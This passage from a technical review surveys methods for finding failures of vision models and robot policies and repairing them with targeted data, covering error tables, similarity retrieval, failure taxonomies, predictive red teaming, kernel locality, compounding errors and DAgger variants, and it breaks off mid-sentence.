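People can spot a cause such as an orange car behind traffic cones in one picture, but with hundreds of failures, engineers need a way to find what recurs. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *error table* for this purpose. Each row is a *counterexample*, an input that the model gets wrong, and each column is a feature of that input, such as the background, the car model or the brightness.

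The team could fill in the columns automatically because they had generated the pictures themselves. Their generator pasted one to three cars onto a road scene, choosing from 36 car models and 35 backgrounds, and adjusted brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because it placed each car, it could also supply the correct label. They tested squeezeDet, a neural network that detects cars, and measured its *precision*, the share of reported cars that are real, and its *recall*, the share of real cars that it reports. A picture counted as a counterexample if either fell below 75%.

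For features without a natural order, such as car model, the analysis counts which combinations occur most often. In one set of 500 counterexamples, the most notable combination was a forest road with one white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera. The team summarised this as a failure to detect white cars driving away on forest roads, but the combination appeared in only 13 counterexamples (2.6%).

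Counting failures alone can also mislead, because a feature may be common among failures simply because it is common everywhere. Suppose a network fails on 300 of 10,000 pictures, and white cars appear in 120 of the failures and forest roads in 90. If 4,000 of all the pictures contain white cars, their failure rate is 3%, the same as the overall rate. If only 1,000 show forest roads, their failure rate is 9%. The team should therefore collect more pictures of forest roads, even though white cars appear in more failures. Engineers cannot calculate these rates from an error table that lists only counterexamples, so they also need to record the features of the successful cases.

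For features with a natural order, such as brightness, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. They interpret a feature's weight in that direction inconsistently. By their definition, a large weight means that the feature hardly matters, because the network fails whatever its value, but in their experiments they treat it as a sign that the network is sensitive to the feature. In either case, they set the generator to vary the features with large weights more.

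Narrowing the generator to the patterns in the table produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling. A Halton sequence produced 287 without analysing any failures, so spreading the samples more evenly was enough to get much of the improvement.

The retraining experiment started with a network trained on 1,500 random pictures, which had a precision and recall of about 98% on ordinary test pictures. For each search method, the team generated 1,500 counterexamples, added half to the training data and kept half for testing. They also trained one network with only 250 pictures generated from the error table, and another with pictures altered by the usual cropping, flipping and blurring. The results below are for a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four search methods.

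| Added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred pictures | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 counterexamples, uniform random search | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 counterexamples, random search with a minimum spacing | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| 750 counterexamples, Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 750 counterexamples, cross-entropy method | 78.4% | 78.7% |
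| 250 pictures guided by the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The error table matched uniform random search with a third as many added pictures. The cross-entropy method found the hardest pictures, on which the original network's precision was only 37%, but training on them improved recall the least, which supports the case for variety. The experiment does not include a network trained on 750 new pictures chosen without regard to failure, so some of the improvement may come from simply adding new pictures rather than from choosing ones the network got wrong.

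Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the cycle. Finding enough counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They regard the increasing time as an informal sign that the network had become more reliable, but it is evidence only about failures that their sampler can find in images that their generator can produce.

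Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues built error tables into VerifAI, where the rows can also be closed-loop failures, such as the collision with the orange car. The toolkit can produce new training data by sampling rows, taking the rows most similar to one another, or generating new cases from the principal component analysis. Someone still has to choose the columns in advance. If no column records whether the road is wet, the table cannot show that the network fails on wet roads.

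### Using failures as search queries

Outside a simulator, developers can't request images with chosen features, and real photographs don't come with a list of what they contain. *Data-Centric Debugging* (Singla, Chegini and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for named features by starting from a few misclassified photographs and retrieving similar ones from a large pool.

They worked with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and chose 160 classes on which 20 otherwise accurate networks did poorly. They searched the photo site Flickr for the name of each class and gathered about 952,000 pictures. The labels were unreliable because a picture that matches a search term may not show the object. They also removed pictures that were too similar to the test images, since training on near-copies would have inflated the results.

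They then split the photographs that a network had misclassified into 1,031 *seeds* and 719 held-out failures. For each seed, the method works as follows:

1. A separate vision network called DINO converts the seed and the pool pictures into lists of numbers.
2. The method measures the distance between the seed's list and those of the pool pictures that carry the same label.
3. It adds the 46 nearest pictures to the training data, without using any picture twice.

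This gave 47,426 new pictures. Restricting the search to the same label mattered because searching the whole pool with a photograph of a king snake returned visually similar pictures without a king snake in them. The team chose DINO because its matches preserved both the object and the setting more often than those of the other networks they tried. The setting matters because more pictures of frogs on leaves are not much help to a network that fails on frogs in snow.

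The team trained a new network on the enlarged data and tested it on the 719 failures held out from the retrieval. It classified 213 of them correctly (29.62%). A network trained with the same number of pictures chosen at random from the same classes classified 145 correctly (20.17%), and one trained with the entire pool reached 23.09%. The original network scored 0% because the test consisted of its own mistakes. Almost any retrained network would get some of them right, so the fair comparison is with the random choice.

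On the ordinary ImageNet test for the 160 classes, adding the whole pool lowered accuracy from 62.89% to 49.22%, while adding only the retrieved pictures raised it to 64.62%. For noisy data, then, selection matters more than quantity. Accuracy on the seeds, the failures used for collection, was 36.28%. This was higher than on the held-out failures, so a team that tested only on the seeds would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

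Similarity search finds more pictures like the ones the network fails on, but it doesn't explain why the network fails. It also compares single pictures, whereas a robot's failure usually develops over a sequence of actions.

### Explaining failures in words

Error tables require someone to choose the columns, and similarity search does not identify the cause of a failure. Vision-language models can avoid both limits because they can describe what happens in a recording without a fixed list of features. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses them to sort recorded failures into types.

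Their method starts from video of each failure, including some frames from before and after it. Most neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the method keeps the frame where the failure occurs and works outwards in both directions, keeping another frame only when it differs enough from the last one kept. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives these frames with a prompt to summarise the scene and the robot's behaviour, and then infer a plausible cause.

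A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorts these written explanations into groups. Because the result depends on the prompt's wording, the method repeats the sorting with several wordings and asks the model to reconcile the results. Each final group has a name, a short description and keywords. The model then assigns every failure to the groups that fit it and marks any that fit none as outliers. The share of failures in each group shows how common that type is.

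Gupta and colleagues first tested this on RoboFail, a set of robot kitchen failures that experts had already explained and sorted into eight types. A language model judged that the generated explanation agreed with the expert's in 76% of the 100 simulated videos and 57% of the 30 real ones. A language model also judged that the groups covered all eight expert types. The combined sorting matched the expert types better than a single sorting did. Individual explanations were less reliable than the overall list of types, which makes sense because a few wrong explanations need not change the list. Wrong explanations do affect the estimate of how common each type is, which a team might use to divide its budget.

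The team then collected training data for a robot that uses a camera to navigate a simulated office building. The method grouped recordings of the robot's collisions, and the groups included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps. Some groups, including glass doors and blank walls, matched causes that Chakraborty and Bansal had already identified by inspecting the results of a reachability analysis.

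The team used the groups to find risky parts of the building, collected demonstrations there and trained the policy further with 40,000 additional samples. The failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the team collected the same number of samples uniformly.

This comparison is more informative than most because both policies received the same amount of new data. But the researchers call it a proof of concept. They report no repeated runs or error bars, and do not say how many test runs they made or how they chose the starting points. If the tests concentrated on the risky areas, the results would favour the policy trained on the targeted data.

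The experiment also does not show whether the explanations were necessary. The researchers did not test the simpler plan of collecting data around the places where the robot had crashed, which might have worked as well in the same building. The advantage of a named type, such as blank walls or thin objects, is that a team can also look for it in another building, where the old crash locations are useless.

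Gupta and colleagues warn that the models may produce plausible but wrong explanations. If a robot hits a glass door and the explanation blames a narrow gap, the team would collect demonstrations of driving through gaps, and the robot would keep hitting glass. Gupta and colleagues suggest checking explanations in simulation or with causal tests. Chakraborty and Bansal ran such a test when they covered the painted side marking on the runway.

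The most common type of failure is not always the one to fix first. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to search for changes to an input that make a model fail, such as combinations of rotation, darkening and colour saturation. A person then looks at a summary and selects the failures to correct by further training. In the paper's example, an object detector fails equally often in rain and snow. If the vehicle will operate in a tropical city, the person can discard the snow failures and focus on rain.

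### Predicting where a robot will fail

All these methods need failures to work from, and each failure takes time to produce on a physical robot. *Red teaming* means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to predict which conditions will make a robot fail without running it in those conditions, then use the predictions to decide what data to collect.

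The robot arm had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and the same pink table background. In these conditions it succeeded about 65% of the time. Its weaknesses were hard to guess. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres reduced its success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

The method, called RoboART, starts from ordinary camera pictures taken at the beginning of a task. An image-editing model changes one thing in each picture, such as the colour of the light, and a vision-language model discards edits that did not work. The policy's own network then converts each edited picture into a list of numbers, and the method measures how far this list is from those of the nearest ordinary pictures. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it flags the picture as abnormal. The predicted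 success rate for a condition is

predicted success = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged.

Because the robot is known to fail about 35% of the time in ordinary conditions, the team sets the threshold so that about 35% of ordinary pictures exceed it. If 90 of 100 pictures edited to show blue light exceed that threshold, the predicted success rate under blue light is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for two policies in twelve changed conditions, with more than 500 trials on the real robot. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Each condition had only about 20 trials, so the measured success rates were also uncertain, with a standard error of roughly 11 points when the true rate was near 50%. The predicted ranking of the conditions matters more for data collection, and it correlated well with the real ranking (0.8 and 0.7 for the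 two policies, where 1 is a perfect match).

These results are compatible with those from TaxiNet, where a measure of image unfamiliarity missed many of the states that led to failure. That measure had to classify individual states correctly, whereas RoboART only has to get the average right for a whole condition, so errors on single images can cancel out.

The first policy was predicted to do worst under blue light, at a changed table height and against a blue background. The team collected about 100 demonstrations in each condition, which took about an hour per condition, and trained the policy further on a mixture of old and new data. Its success rate in those three conditions rose to two to seven times its previous level. It also improved in ordinary conditions, and rose by a factor of two to five under other lights and backgrounds for which the team had collected no new data.

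The gains in these other conditions make the result more useful but harder to interpret. They suggest that the policy, first trained with a single background, benefited from seeing any variation in colour and light. The team compared the retrained policy with the original, not with one trained on 300 demonstrations spread over all the conditions. The experiment therefore shows that the new data helped, but not how much of the gain came from choosing the worst conditions. Gupta and colleagues' navigation test does include such a comparison, though in simulation.

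RoboART can only rank conditions that somebody thought to include, and only if the change is visible. It would not detect a problem with heavier objects that look the same. The edited pictures are also imperfect, because changing the colour of the light leaves the shadows as they were. Because the method examines only the first picture of each attempt, it can identify blue light as a condition that needs more demonstrations, but not the point in the grasp where the policy starts to go wrong.

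## Why training on failure samples may repair only nearby behaviour

After a search finds a set of failures, developers can label those samples with the correct answers and train the policy on them. The policy then usually does well on the samples themselves, but the system may go on failing almost as often as before. One cause is that correcting a neural network's output for one input mostly affects its outputs for similar inputs. Another is that a failure may become visible only long after the mistake that caused it, when the system may no longer be able to recover.

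### How far one training step reaches

Let f(x, w) be a network's output for an input x, where w stands for all its adjustable weights. Training on x with the correct answer y moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error L. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, work out what this step does to the output for some other input x′. If the step size η is small,

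change in f(x′) ≈ −η · (∂L/∂f) · ⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩.

The factor ∂L/∂f measures the error at x, the input used for training. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight changed slightly. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′) entry by entry and adds up the results. This inner product is large when the outputs for x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way, and near zero when they depend on different ones.

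The table of these inner products for every pair of training inputs is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny change in the weights. K(x′, x) denotes one entry.

Suppose TaxiNet's network overestimates the aircraft's offset by 3 metres in picture x. With the squared error L = ½(f − y)², ∂L/∂f is 3. Let K(x, x) be 1, and let the kernel between x and another picture be 0.9 for one taken half a metre further along and 0.1 for one taken 30 metres earlier. A training step on x with η = 0.1 lowers the estimate by 0.3 metres at x, 0.27 metres in the neighbouring picture and 0.03 metres in the earlier one. If the kernel stayed fixed and training continued on x alone until its error was gone, the earlier picture's estimate would fall by only 0.3 metres in total. If that picture also started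 with a 3-metre overestimate, 2.7 metres of it would remain.

The neighbouring estimate would fall by 2.7 metres, which would improve it only if it was also too high and would make a correct estimate wrong. The usual protection is to keep such pictures in the training set with their own labels. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, if the kernel is positive definite (which here means that no training example's gradient is a combination of the others'), some change of the weights can correct all the training errors together. This result does not apply to pictures outside the training set.

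He and Su tested how influence falls with distance. They trained networks to separate two classes of points arranged in artificial shapes and, after each training step, compared the change in the network's output at x′ with the change at x. In nonlinear networks, the relative change fell steadily as the distance between the points grew, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92 for the two shapes. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were only −0.48 and −0.14.

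They explain the difference using a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is active for some inputs and outputs zero for the rest, so a training step on x affects x′ only through units active for both. If 1,000 units are active for x and 300 of those are also active for x′, the relative change at x′ is about 30% of what it would be in a linear network, where every unit always contributes.

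The formula describes one small training step, so it does not predict how far a real repair will spread. The kernel itself can also change during training, as *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) points out. It stays almost constant only in very wide networks trained with very small steps. It may change less during fine-tuning. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. He and Su's experiments used classifiers, not closed-loop controllers.

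"Nearby" also refers to closeness in the network's gradients rather than physical distance. Pictures from different airports can be close, and a change in light can put two pictures from the same spot far apart if it changes what the network responds to. The failure detector that Chakraborty and colleagues trained shows how specific learning can be. It recognised many pictures in which runway markings would mislead TaxiNet, but did poorly on a test runway with misleading yellow lines because none of its training runways had such lines.

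Since resemblance is hard to judge by eye, some teams estimate the influence of training data directly. *CUPID* (2025) runs a trained robot policy, records which runs succeed, and uses *influence functions*, a related gradient calculation, to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to success. It then removes harmful demonstrations or chooses new ones based on these estimates. In its experiments, choosing demonstrations by some intuitive measures of quality led to worse policies than choosing at random. *TUCO* (2026) applies a similar calculation to choose simulated demonstrations for a real robot. It estimates each demonstration's effect on several recorded runs separately, so it can look for demonstrations that complement one another. Near-identical failure samples would probably do poorly on that criterion, however severe the failures were.

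### Correct answers that come too late

Even a repair that spreads well can be in the wrong place. In closed loop, an early mistake leads to states that the policy would otherwise never have visited, and its training may not have covered them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can affect a policy trained only on an expert's demonstrations. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in the states the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost J satisfies

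J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square arises because one mistake can lead to many more. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a policy would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average if a mistake had no effect on later steps. If the first mistake instead takes the policy into unfamiliar states, where every later action is also wrong, the average rises to about 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises it to about 19, nearly four times as many. The bound gives 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200.

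The bound describes the worst case, and many policies do better. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that for some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of the run's length. They also give a second bound for when ε is measured in the states that the policy itself visits:

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

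Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 3 and the same T and ε, the extra cost is at most 0.3. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound rises to 10 again. The guarantee for DAgger, which collects labels in the states the learner visits, is therefore much weaker when mistakes are irreversible.

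Failure samples usually come from the end of this process. Training on a label for the last state of a failed run reduces the error in that state, but it may not reduce the earlier error that led the system there.

*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) sorted 424 recorded robot-arm failures by the earliest meaningful fault in each. A vision-language model proposed the categories and people corrected them. The earliest fault was a failed grasp in 63.0% of the failures and no attempted action in 22.6%. Only 0.5% began with an unstable stack and 0.2% with an object dropped in transit. For most of these failures, a label showing where the object should have ended up would come long after the step that needed correcting.

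### Failures that no label prevents

Some samples come from unrecoverable states, where even an expert cannot demonstrate how to stay on the runway. Pictures from these states can still have some use when the label is a position, because the position can still be labelled correctly. Training on a picture taken 9.5 metres from the centreline cannot save an aircraft that is already there and pointing outwards, but it may improve the estimate at 8 metres, where the aircraft can still turn back. This benefit depends on the two pictures having similar gradients.

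The effect of timing is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a policy takes a wrong branch in 10% of its runs and never recovers. If p is the probability of taking the wrong branch and r the probability of recovering afterwards, the failure rate is

p × (1 − r).

| What the new data teaches | p | r | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| The correct answer at the unrecoverable last step | 10% | 0% | 10% |
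| The correct branch, halving the first error | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Recovery midway, with 80% success | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| The correct branch and recovery | 5% | 80% | 1% |

Even if the labels at the last step were perfect and the retrained policy reproduced all of them, every failure could still occur. A team that tested the policy only on held-out samples from that step would think the repair had worked.

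The order in which a team spends its budget also matters. Halving the rate of first errors lowers the failure rate by 5 percentage points on its own, but by only 1 point once the policy recovers from 80% of its wrong turns. Both repairs are more valuable in longer tasks. If a run contains five such branches and any unrecovered error ruins it, the original policy fails in 41% of runs. The failure rate falls to 23% with half as many first errors, 10% with recovery, and 5% with both.

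These figures assume that the new data has no side effects. If the recovery demonstrations raised the rate of wrong turns from 10% to 12%, the failure rate with recovery would be 2.4% instead of 2%. The side effects can be larger, as retraining TaxiNet showed.

### Retraining TaxiNet on its failures

Chakraborty and colleagues took failure pictures from inside the backward reachable tubes for one runway, KMWH, in clear weather in the morning and at night. They labelled each picture with the aircraft's true position and heading, and added the pictures to the public dataset originally used to train TaxiNet's network. Then they trained the existing network further on the combined data, without changing the training settings. They had to repeat the failure pictures to give them enough weight against the original ones.

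After one round of this, the overall volume of the tube had shrunk by 20%. On a second runway, KATL, the network's average prediction error across 125 random runs fell by 10%. None of the added pictures came from KATL, so the improvement extended beyond the runway where the team had collected its data.

However, in one region of KATL's state space, the original controller had been safer than the retrained one. The team attributes this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier abilities while learning from new data. The kernel formula suggests that this may happen because a correction learned from KMWH also shifts the estimates for KATL pictures with similar gradients, including some that needed no correction. With the retrained controller, the aircraft also still left the KATL runway where another runway merges from the right. The added data contained no such merger,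 so the network could not learn from it which runway to follow.

The fall in prediction error is weak evidence about safety at KATL, since prediction error is a poor guide to which states lead off the runway. The 20% figure is more relevant, but the team did not train a control network on the same number of ordinary pictures, so some of the gain may have come from more training or more data. This comparison can matter. In Fremont and colleagues' experiment with the runway crossing, extra pictures of the trouble spot lowered TaxiNet's success rate, while general pictures raised it.

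Even ideal retraining could not have removed the whole tube, since part of it remains with perfect position estimates.

### The fallback that slows the aircraft

The runtime fallback reduced the tube by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83% of the analysed volume. That is about twice the reduction from retraining, but the baselines may differ. The paper gives no starting volume for retraining and does not specify which runway or conditions "overall" covers. If retraining had also started from 25.75%, it would have left 20.6%.

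The result also depends on which detector triggers the fallback. In the 2023 version of the work, Gupta and colleagues used the same slowing rule with an earlier detector on a single KMWH test case. The tube shrank from the same 25.75% to 18.24%, a 29% reduction.

More importantly, the two methods change different parts of the system. Retraining improves the network's estimates but doesn't change which actions the aircraft can take. The fallback adds an action, slowing down, without changing the network, so it can prevent failures from some starts where no amount of training data would help. But the aircraft also slows down or stops whenever the detector raises a false alarm, and running the detector continuously lowered the processing rate from 33 to 25 pictures per second.

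Some of the 42% may also be failures that were only postponed. The rule lowers the speed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged picture, so an aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second needs 500 flagged pictures to stop. At 25 pictures per second, that takes 20 seconds, but the team's tubes covered only the first 10. A slowed aircraft could still be on the runway after 10 seconds and leave it later.

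The team also tried a fallback that replaced the network's estimates with noisy satellite positioning whenever the detector raised an alarm. This, too, made the tube much smaller, though they give no percentage. This fallback is closer to what ideal retraining would achieve, because it corrects the estimates and leaves the steering and speed unchanged.

### When failure samples are enough

Locality is less of a problem when many failures share one visible cause, such as the painted side marking that TaxiNet misidentified as the centreline. Pictures that contain the marking probably have similar gradients, and they all need the same kind of correction, so training on some should help with the rest. The correct answer is also available while the aircraft can still turn. Retraining greatly reduced the number of failed runs at KMWH, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure the marking failures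 separately, so this explanation of their result is plausible but untested.

*Failing Forward* provides stronger evidence that learning from failures can help beyond the original situations. Zheng and colleagues used a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. They first trained it on 1,500 successful demonstrations in a simulator and let it attempt the tasks. When it failed, a motion planner (a program that computes a path for the arm) replanned the movement to complete the task. They added these corrected runs to the training data and retrained the model.

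They then tested it on the original tasks, on objects it had not seen, and on cluttered tables. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which they replaced half of the 1,500 successful demonstrations with corrected failures instead of adding the corrected failures to the full set.

| Task | Successes only | Corrections added | Same total, half corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 71.3% | 76.7% | 74.0% |
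| Pull a cube to a target | 60.0% | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| Place a can and a banana on a plate | 39.3% | 56.0% | 46.0% |
| Lift an unfamiliar cylinder | 14.7% | 53.3% | not tested |
| Stack cubes among clutter | 16.0% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Sort unfamiliar fruit among clutter | 10.7% | 54.7% | not tested |

The gains in the unfamiliar settings are between 25 and 44 percentage points, far more than chance would explain in 75 runs per task. They count against the simple claim that data from failures repairs only the situations it came from. On the original tasks, corrected failures also helped more than the same number of ordinary successes, though the improvement was smaller than when the team added data (6.7 points instead of 16.7 for the can and banana). The team did not compare equal amounts of data in the unfamiliar settings, so it is unclear how much of those larger gains came from having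 more demonstrations.

Each corrected run shows a whole movement that ends with the task completed, not just the moment of failure, so the policy can learn from it how to recover as well as what the right action was at one point. In the branch example, such data can raise r and may also lower p. *Failing Forward* therefore supports learning from failures but does not show that labelling their last states would have worked.

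Zheng and colleagues also found a use for failures that nobody had corrected. They trained a second output module on 1,500 failed runs, so that it predicted the movements typical of failure. The robot's movements are built up from random noise in several steps, and at each step the method combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = success prediction − λ × failure prediction.

The weight λ is α(1 − cos θ), where α is a fixed strength and θ is the angle between the two predictions. At the start of a task, successful and failed runs both reach towards the object, so the predictions point the same way and λ is close to zero. Once the failed runs begin to differ, for example by closing the gripper beside the object, λ grows and steers the movement away from the failed behaviour. This works partly because the recordings cover the whole run, including the part before the outcome was decided.

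In a task with a bowl and a spoon, guidance raised the success rate from 38.6% to 50.7% without any corrected runs in the training data. Adding corrected runs raised it to 56.7%. Guidance also improved success on all three unfamiliar tasks by a further 7 to 9 points. On the can-and-banana task, success rose from 56.0% with no failed runs to 68.7% with 750 and 71.3% with all 1,500, so half of the failed runs gave most of the benefit.

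On a real robot arm picking up a yellow cube, guidance raised the success rate from 50% to 92%, over ten trials at each of five starting positions. Both rates come from the same trained model, with and without guidance, so they measure the effect of steering away from failure, not of adding corrected runs to the training data.

### Telling the cases apart

A team can test whether a failure sample is early enough for a correction to work by restarting the run from it with the expert in control. If the expert succeeds, its demonstration can be useful for training. A demonstration that still ends in failure is no use, whether the state may be unrecoverable or the expert may not be good enough. Repeating the test from earlier points in the same run shows how late a correction can start. This is easiest in a simulator, which can return to any recorded state.

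A recoverable sample may still come after the first mistake. Training on it then teaches the policy a useful recovery, but the policy will keep making the mistake. For example, a demonstration that begins with the gripper already closed beside the cube can teach the robot to open the gripper and try again. To make the first grasp more accurate, the team also needs examples from the approach. The branch calculation helps the team decide whether to focus on recovery, which is better when it is reliable, or on preventing the first error, which is better when even the expert can rarely recover.

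How far a repair spreads depends on whether the other failures have the same cause and need the same correction. The side-marking failures seem to meet this condition, but the merging-runway failures at KATL did not, because no added picture resembled them. Majumdar and colleagues' robot arm, however, improved even under lights and backgrounds that the new demonstrations did not cover. A test of how far the repair spreads needs held-out failures from other places and conditions, as well as states where the old policy was safe. Testing only on more samples from the same spot would have missed both the merging-runway failures and the region of KATL that became less safe.

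## Collecting corrections along the learner's own path

Corrections are most useful in the states a policy passes through on its way to a failure, but identifying them in every failed run takes extra work. DAgger (dataset aggregation) avoids that work by asking the expert what to do in every state the policy visits. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and many later methods for correcting robots are variants of it.

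### The DAgger loop

The algorithm has five steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the team trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The current policy runs, and the team records every state it visits.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those states.
4. The team adds these examples to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. The team trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

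After the last round, the team keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

Suppose a taxiing aircraft drifts from the centreline to the runway's edge over eight seconds, and the expert labels five states per second, giving 40 examples. The first few show what the aircraft should have done instead of starting to drift, the next ones show how to recover, and the last few may come from unrecoverable states and be of little use. Nobody has to identify the boundaries between these groups. If the retrained policy fails somewhere else, the next round records the states leading to that failure too.

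An early policy may be so poor that it spends most of its time in states that no later version will visit. DAgger can therefore let the expert choose the action at each step with probability β, which shrinks from round to round (for example 1, 0.5, 0.25). The expert still labels every state, including those where the policy chooses the action.

The guarantee resembles the earlier bounds on J, the cost of a run of T steps, with u again the most that one wrong action can add to it. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states from all N rounds. If N grows roughly in proportion to uT, at least one of the N policies satisfies

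J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant.

The extra cost therefore grows with T, not with its square as it can for a policy trained only on demonstrations. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, which keeps u small.
- Some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert in all the collected states, which keeps ε_N small. This fails if the expert relies on information that the learner's camera does not show.
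- The training error is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. This can hold for simple linear controllers but generally not for neural networks.
- Each round contains unlimited runs. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds in the proof grows with the square of uT.

In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the steering labels, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training and never fell off after 15. Adding more laps driven by the expert did not help, because they were all much alike and none showed how to recover from the learner's mistakes.

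A second test used *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed the character standing right against one. A policy trained on them often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger recorded these stuck states along with the actions the planner chose to escape them, and later policies learned to escape.

### What it costs when the expert is a person

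A planning program can label thousands of states quickly and consistently. A human expert has to supply an action for every state while the learner drives, which is tiring and makes the labels worse. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by watching how the vehicle responds. If the learner has full control, turning the wheel has no effect, so the person gets no feedback. If control switches randomly between the person and the learner, the wheel seems to respond with a delay, and people tend to overcorrect. Letting a partly trained policy drive also puts the vehicle in danger.

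In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the steps the person drove become training examples.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a task in which a car weaves between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the policies started from 10,000 human-labelled examples and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers suspect that the human labels got worse as the learner took more control. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and plain imitation had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues caution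 that they collected too little data on the real car to draw firm conclusions.

They also used the takeovers to calibrate a warning signal. The learner was an ensemble of networks, and whenever the person took over, the team recorded how much the networks' outputs varied, a measure they call *doubt*. They set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the final policy had about one collision per 1,650 metres when it started with doubt below the threshold, and one per 130 metres when it started with doubt above it.

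This result is better than the one for TaxiNet, where five networks agreed on wrong answers in one corner of the state space. But it compares averages over two groups of starting states, so some dangerous states could still have low doubt. Also, the driving policy received a short list of distances and angles rather than camera images.

A person watching one car cannot watch another at the same time, and HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people cannot recognise danger and react in time. Other variants therefore use a learned rule to determine when the expert should take over.

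### Rules for asking for help

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, in which a second network predicts from the camera image whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. In the experiments the threshold was 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, which flagged about 22% of the initial training examples. When the network flags a state, the expert drives, and only flagged states go into the policy's training data.

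The researchers tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator with a handwritten controller as the expert. SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples over three rounds. Ordinary DAgger gathered up to 390,000 examples per round, from which the researchers randomly selected as many as SafeDAgger had added. After the third round, the SafeDAgger policy drove the three test tracks without a crash, and it had improved much faster than the DAgger policy. Since both policies trained on the same number of examples, the advantage came from which states the examples covered. The experiment does not show how well the method works with a human expert, whose reactions are slower and less consistent.

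The size of the steering error is an imperfect guide to danger, for the same reason that TaxiNet's estimation error was. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that a fixed threshold is too strict in open space and too lax beside a wall. Their rule lets the learner act only if it passes two tests:

‖ā − a_expert‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ.

Here, ā is the average action proposed by an ensemble of networks, σ² is the variance of their proposals, and τ and χ are thresholds. The second test assumes that experts avoid danger, so states unlike their demonstrations are probably closer to failure.

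Menda and colleagues compared the two tests on a simulated pendulum, setting the thresholds so that each test let the learner act in an equally large part of the state space. The variance test let the learner act near states it had trained on. The error test also let it act in scattered places where it happened to agree with the expert. On a simulated running robot, they report that the combined rule produced a better policy and was safer during training than either test alone.

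Because the expert supplies an action at every step, there is no delay while a person decides whether to intervene (*CubeDAgger*, 2025). A human expert, however, again faces the problem of labelling actions without controlling the system.

A familiar state can still be risky. A robot threading a ring over a peg has seen the moment of contact in every demonstration, but even a small error there can make it fail. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore ask for help when a state is either unfamiliar or risky. They measure unfamiliarity by the variance of an ensemble, and define

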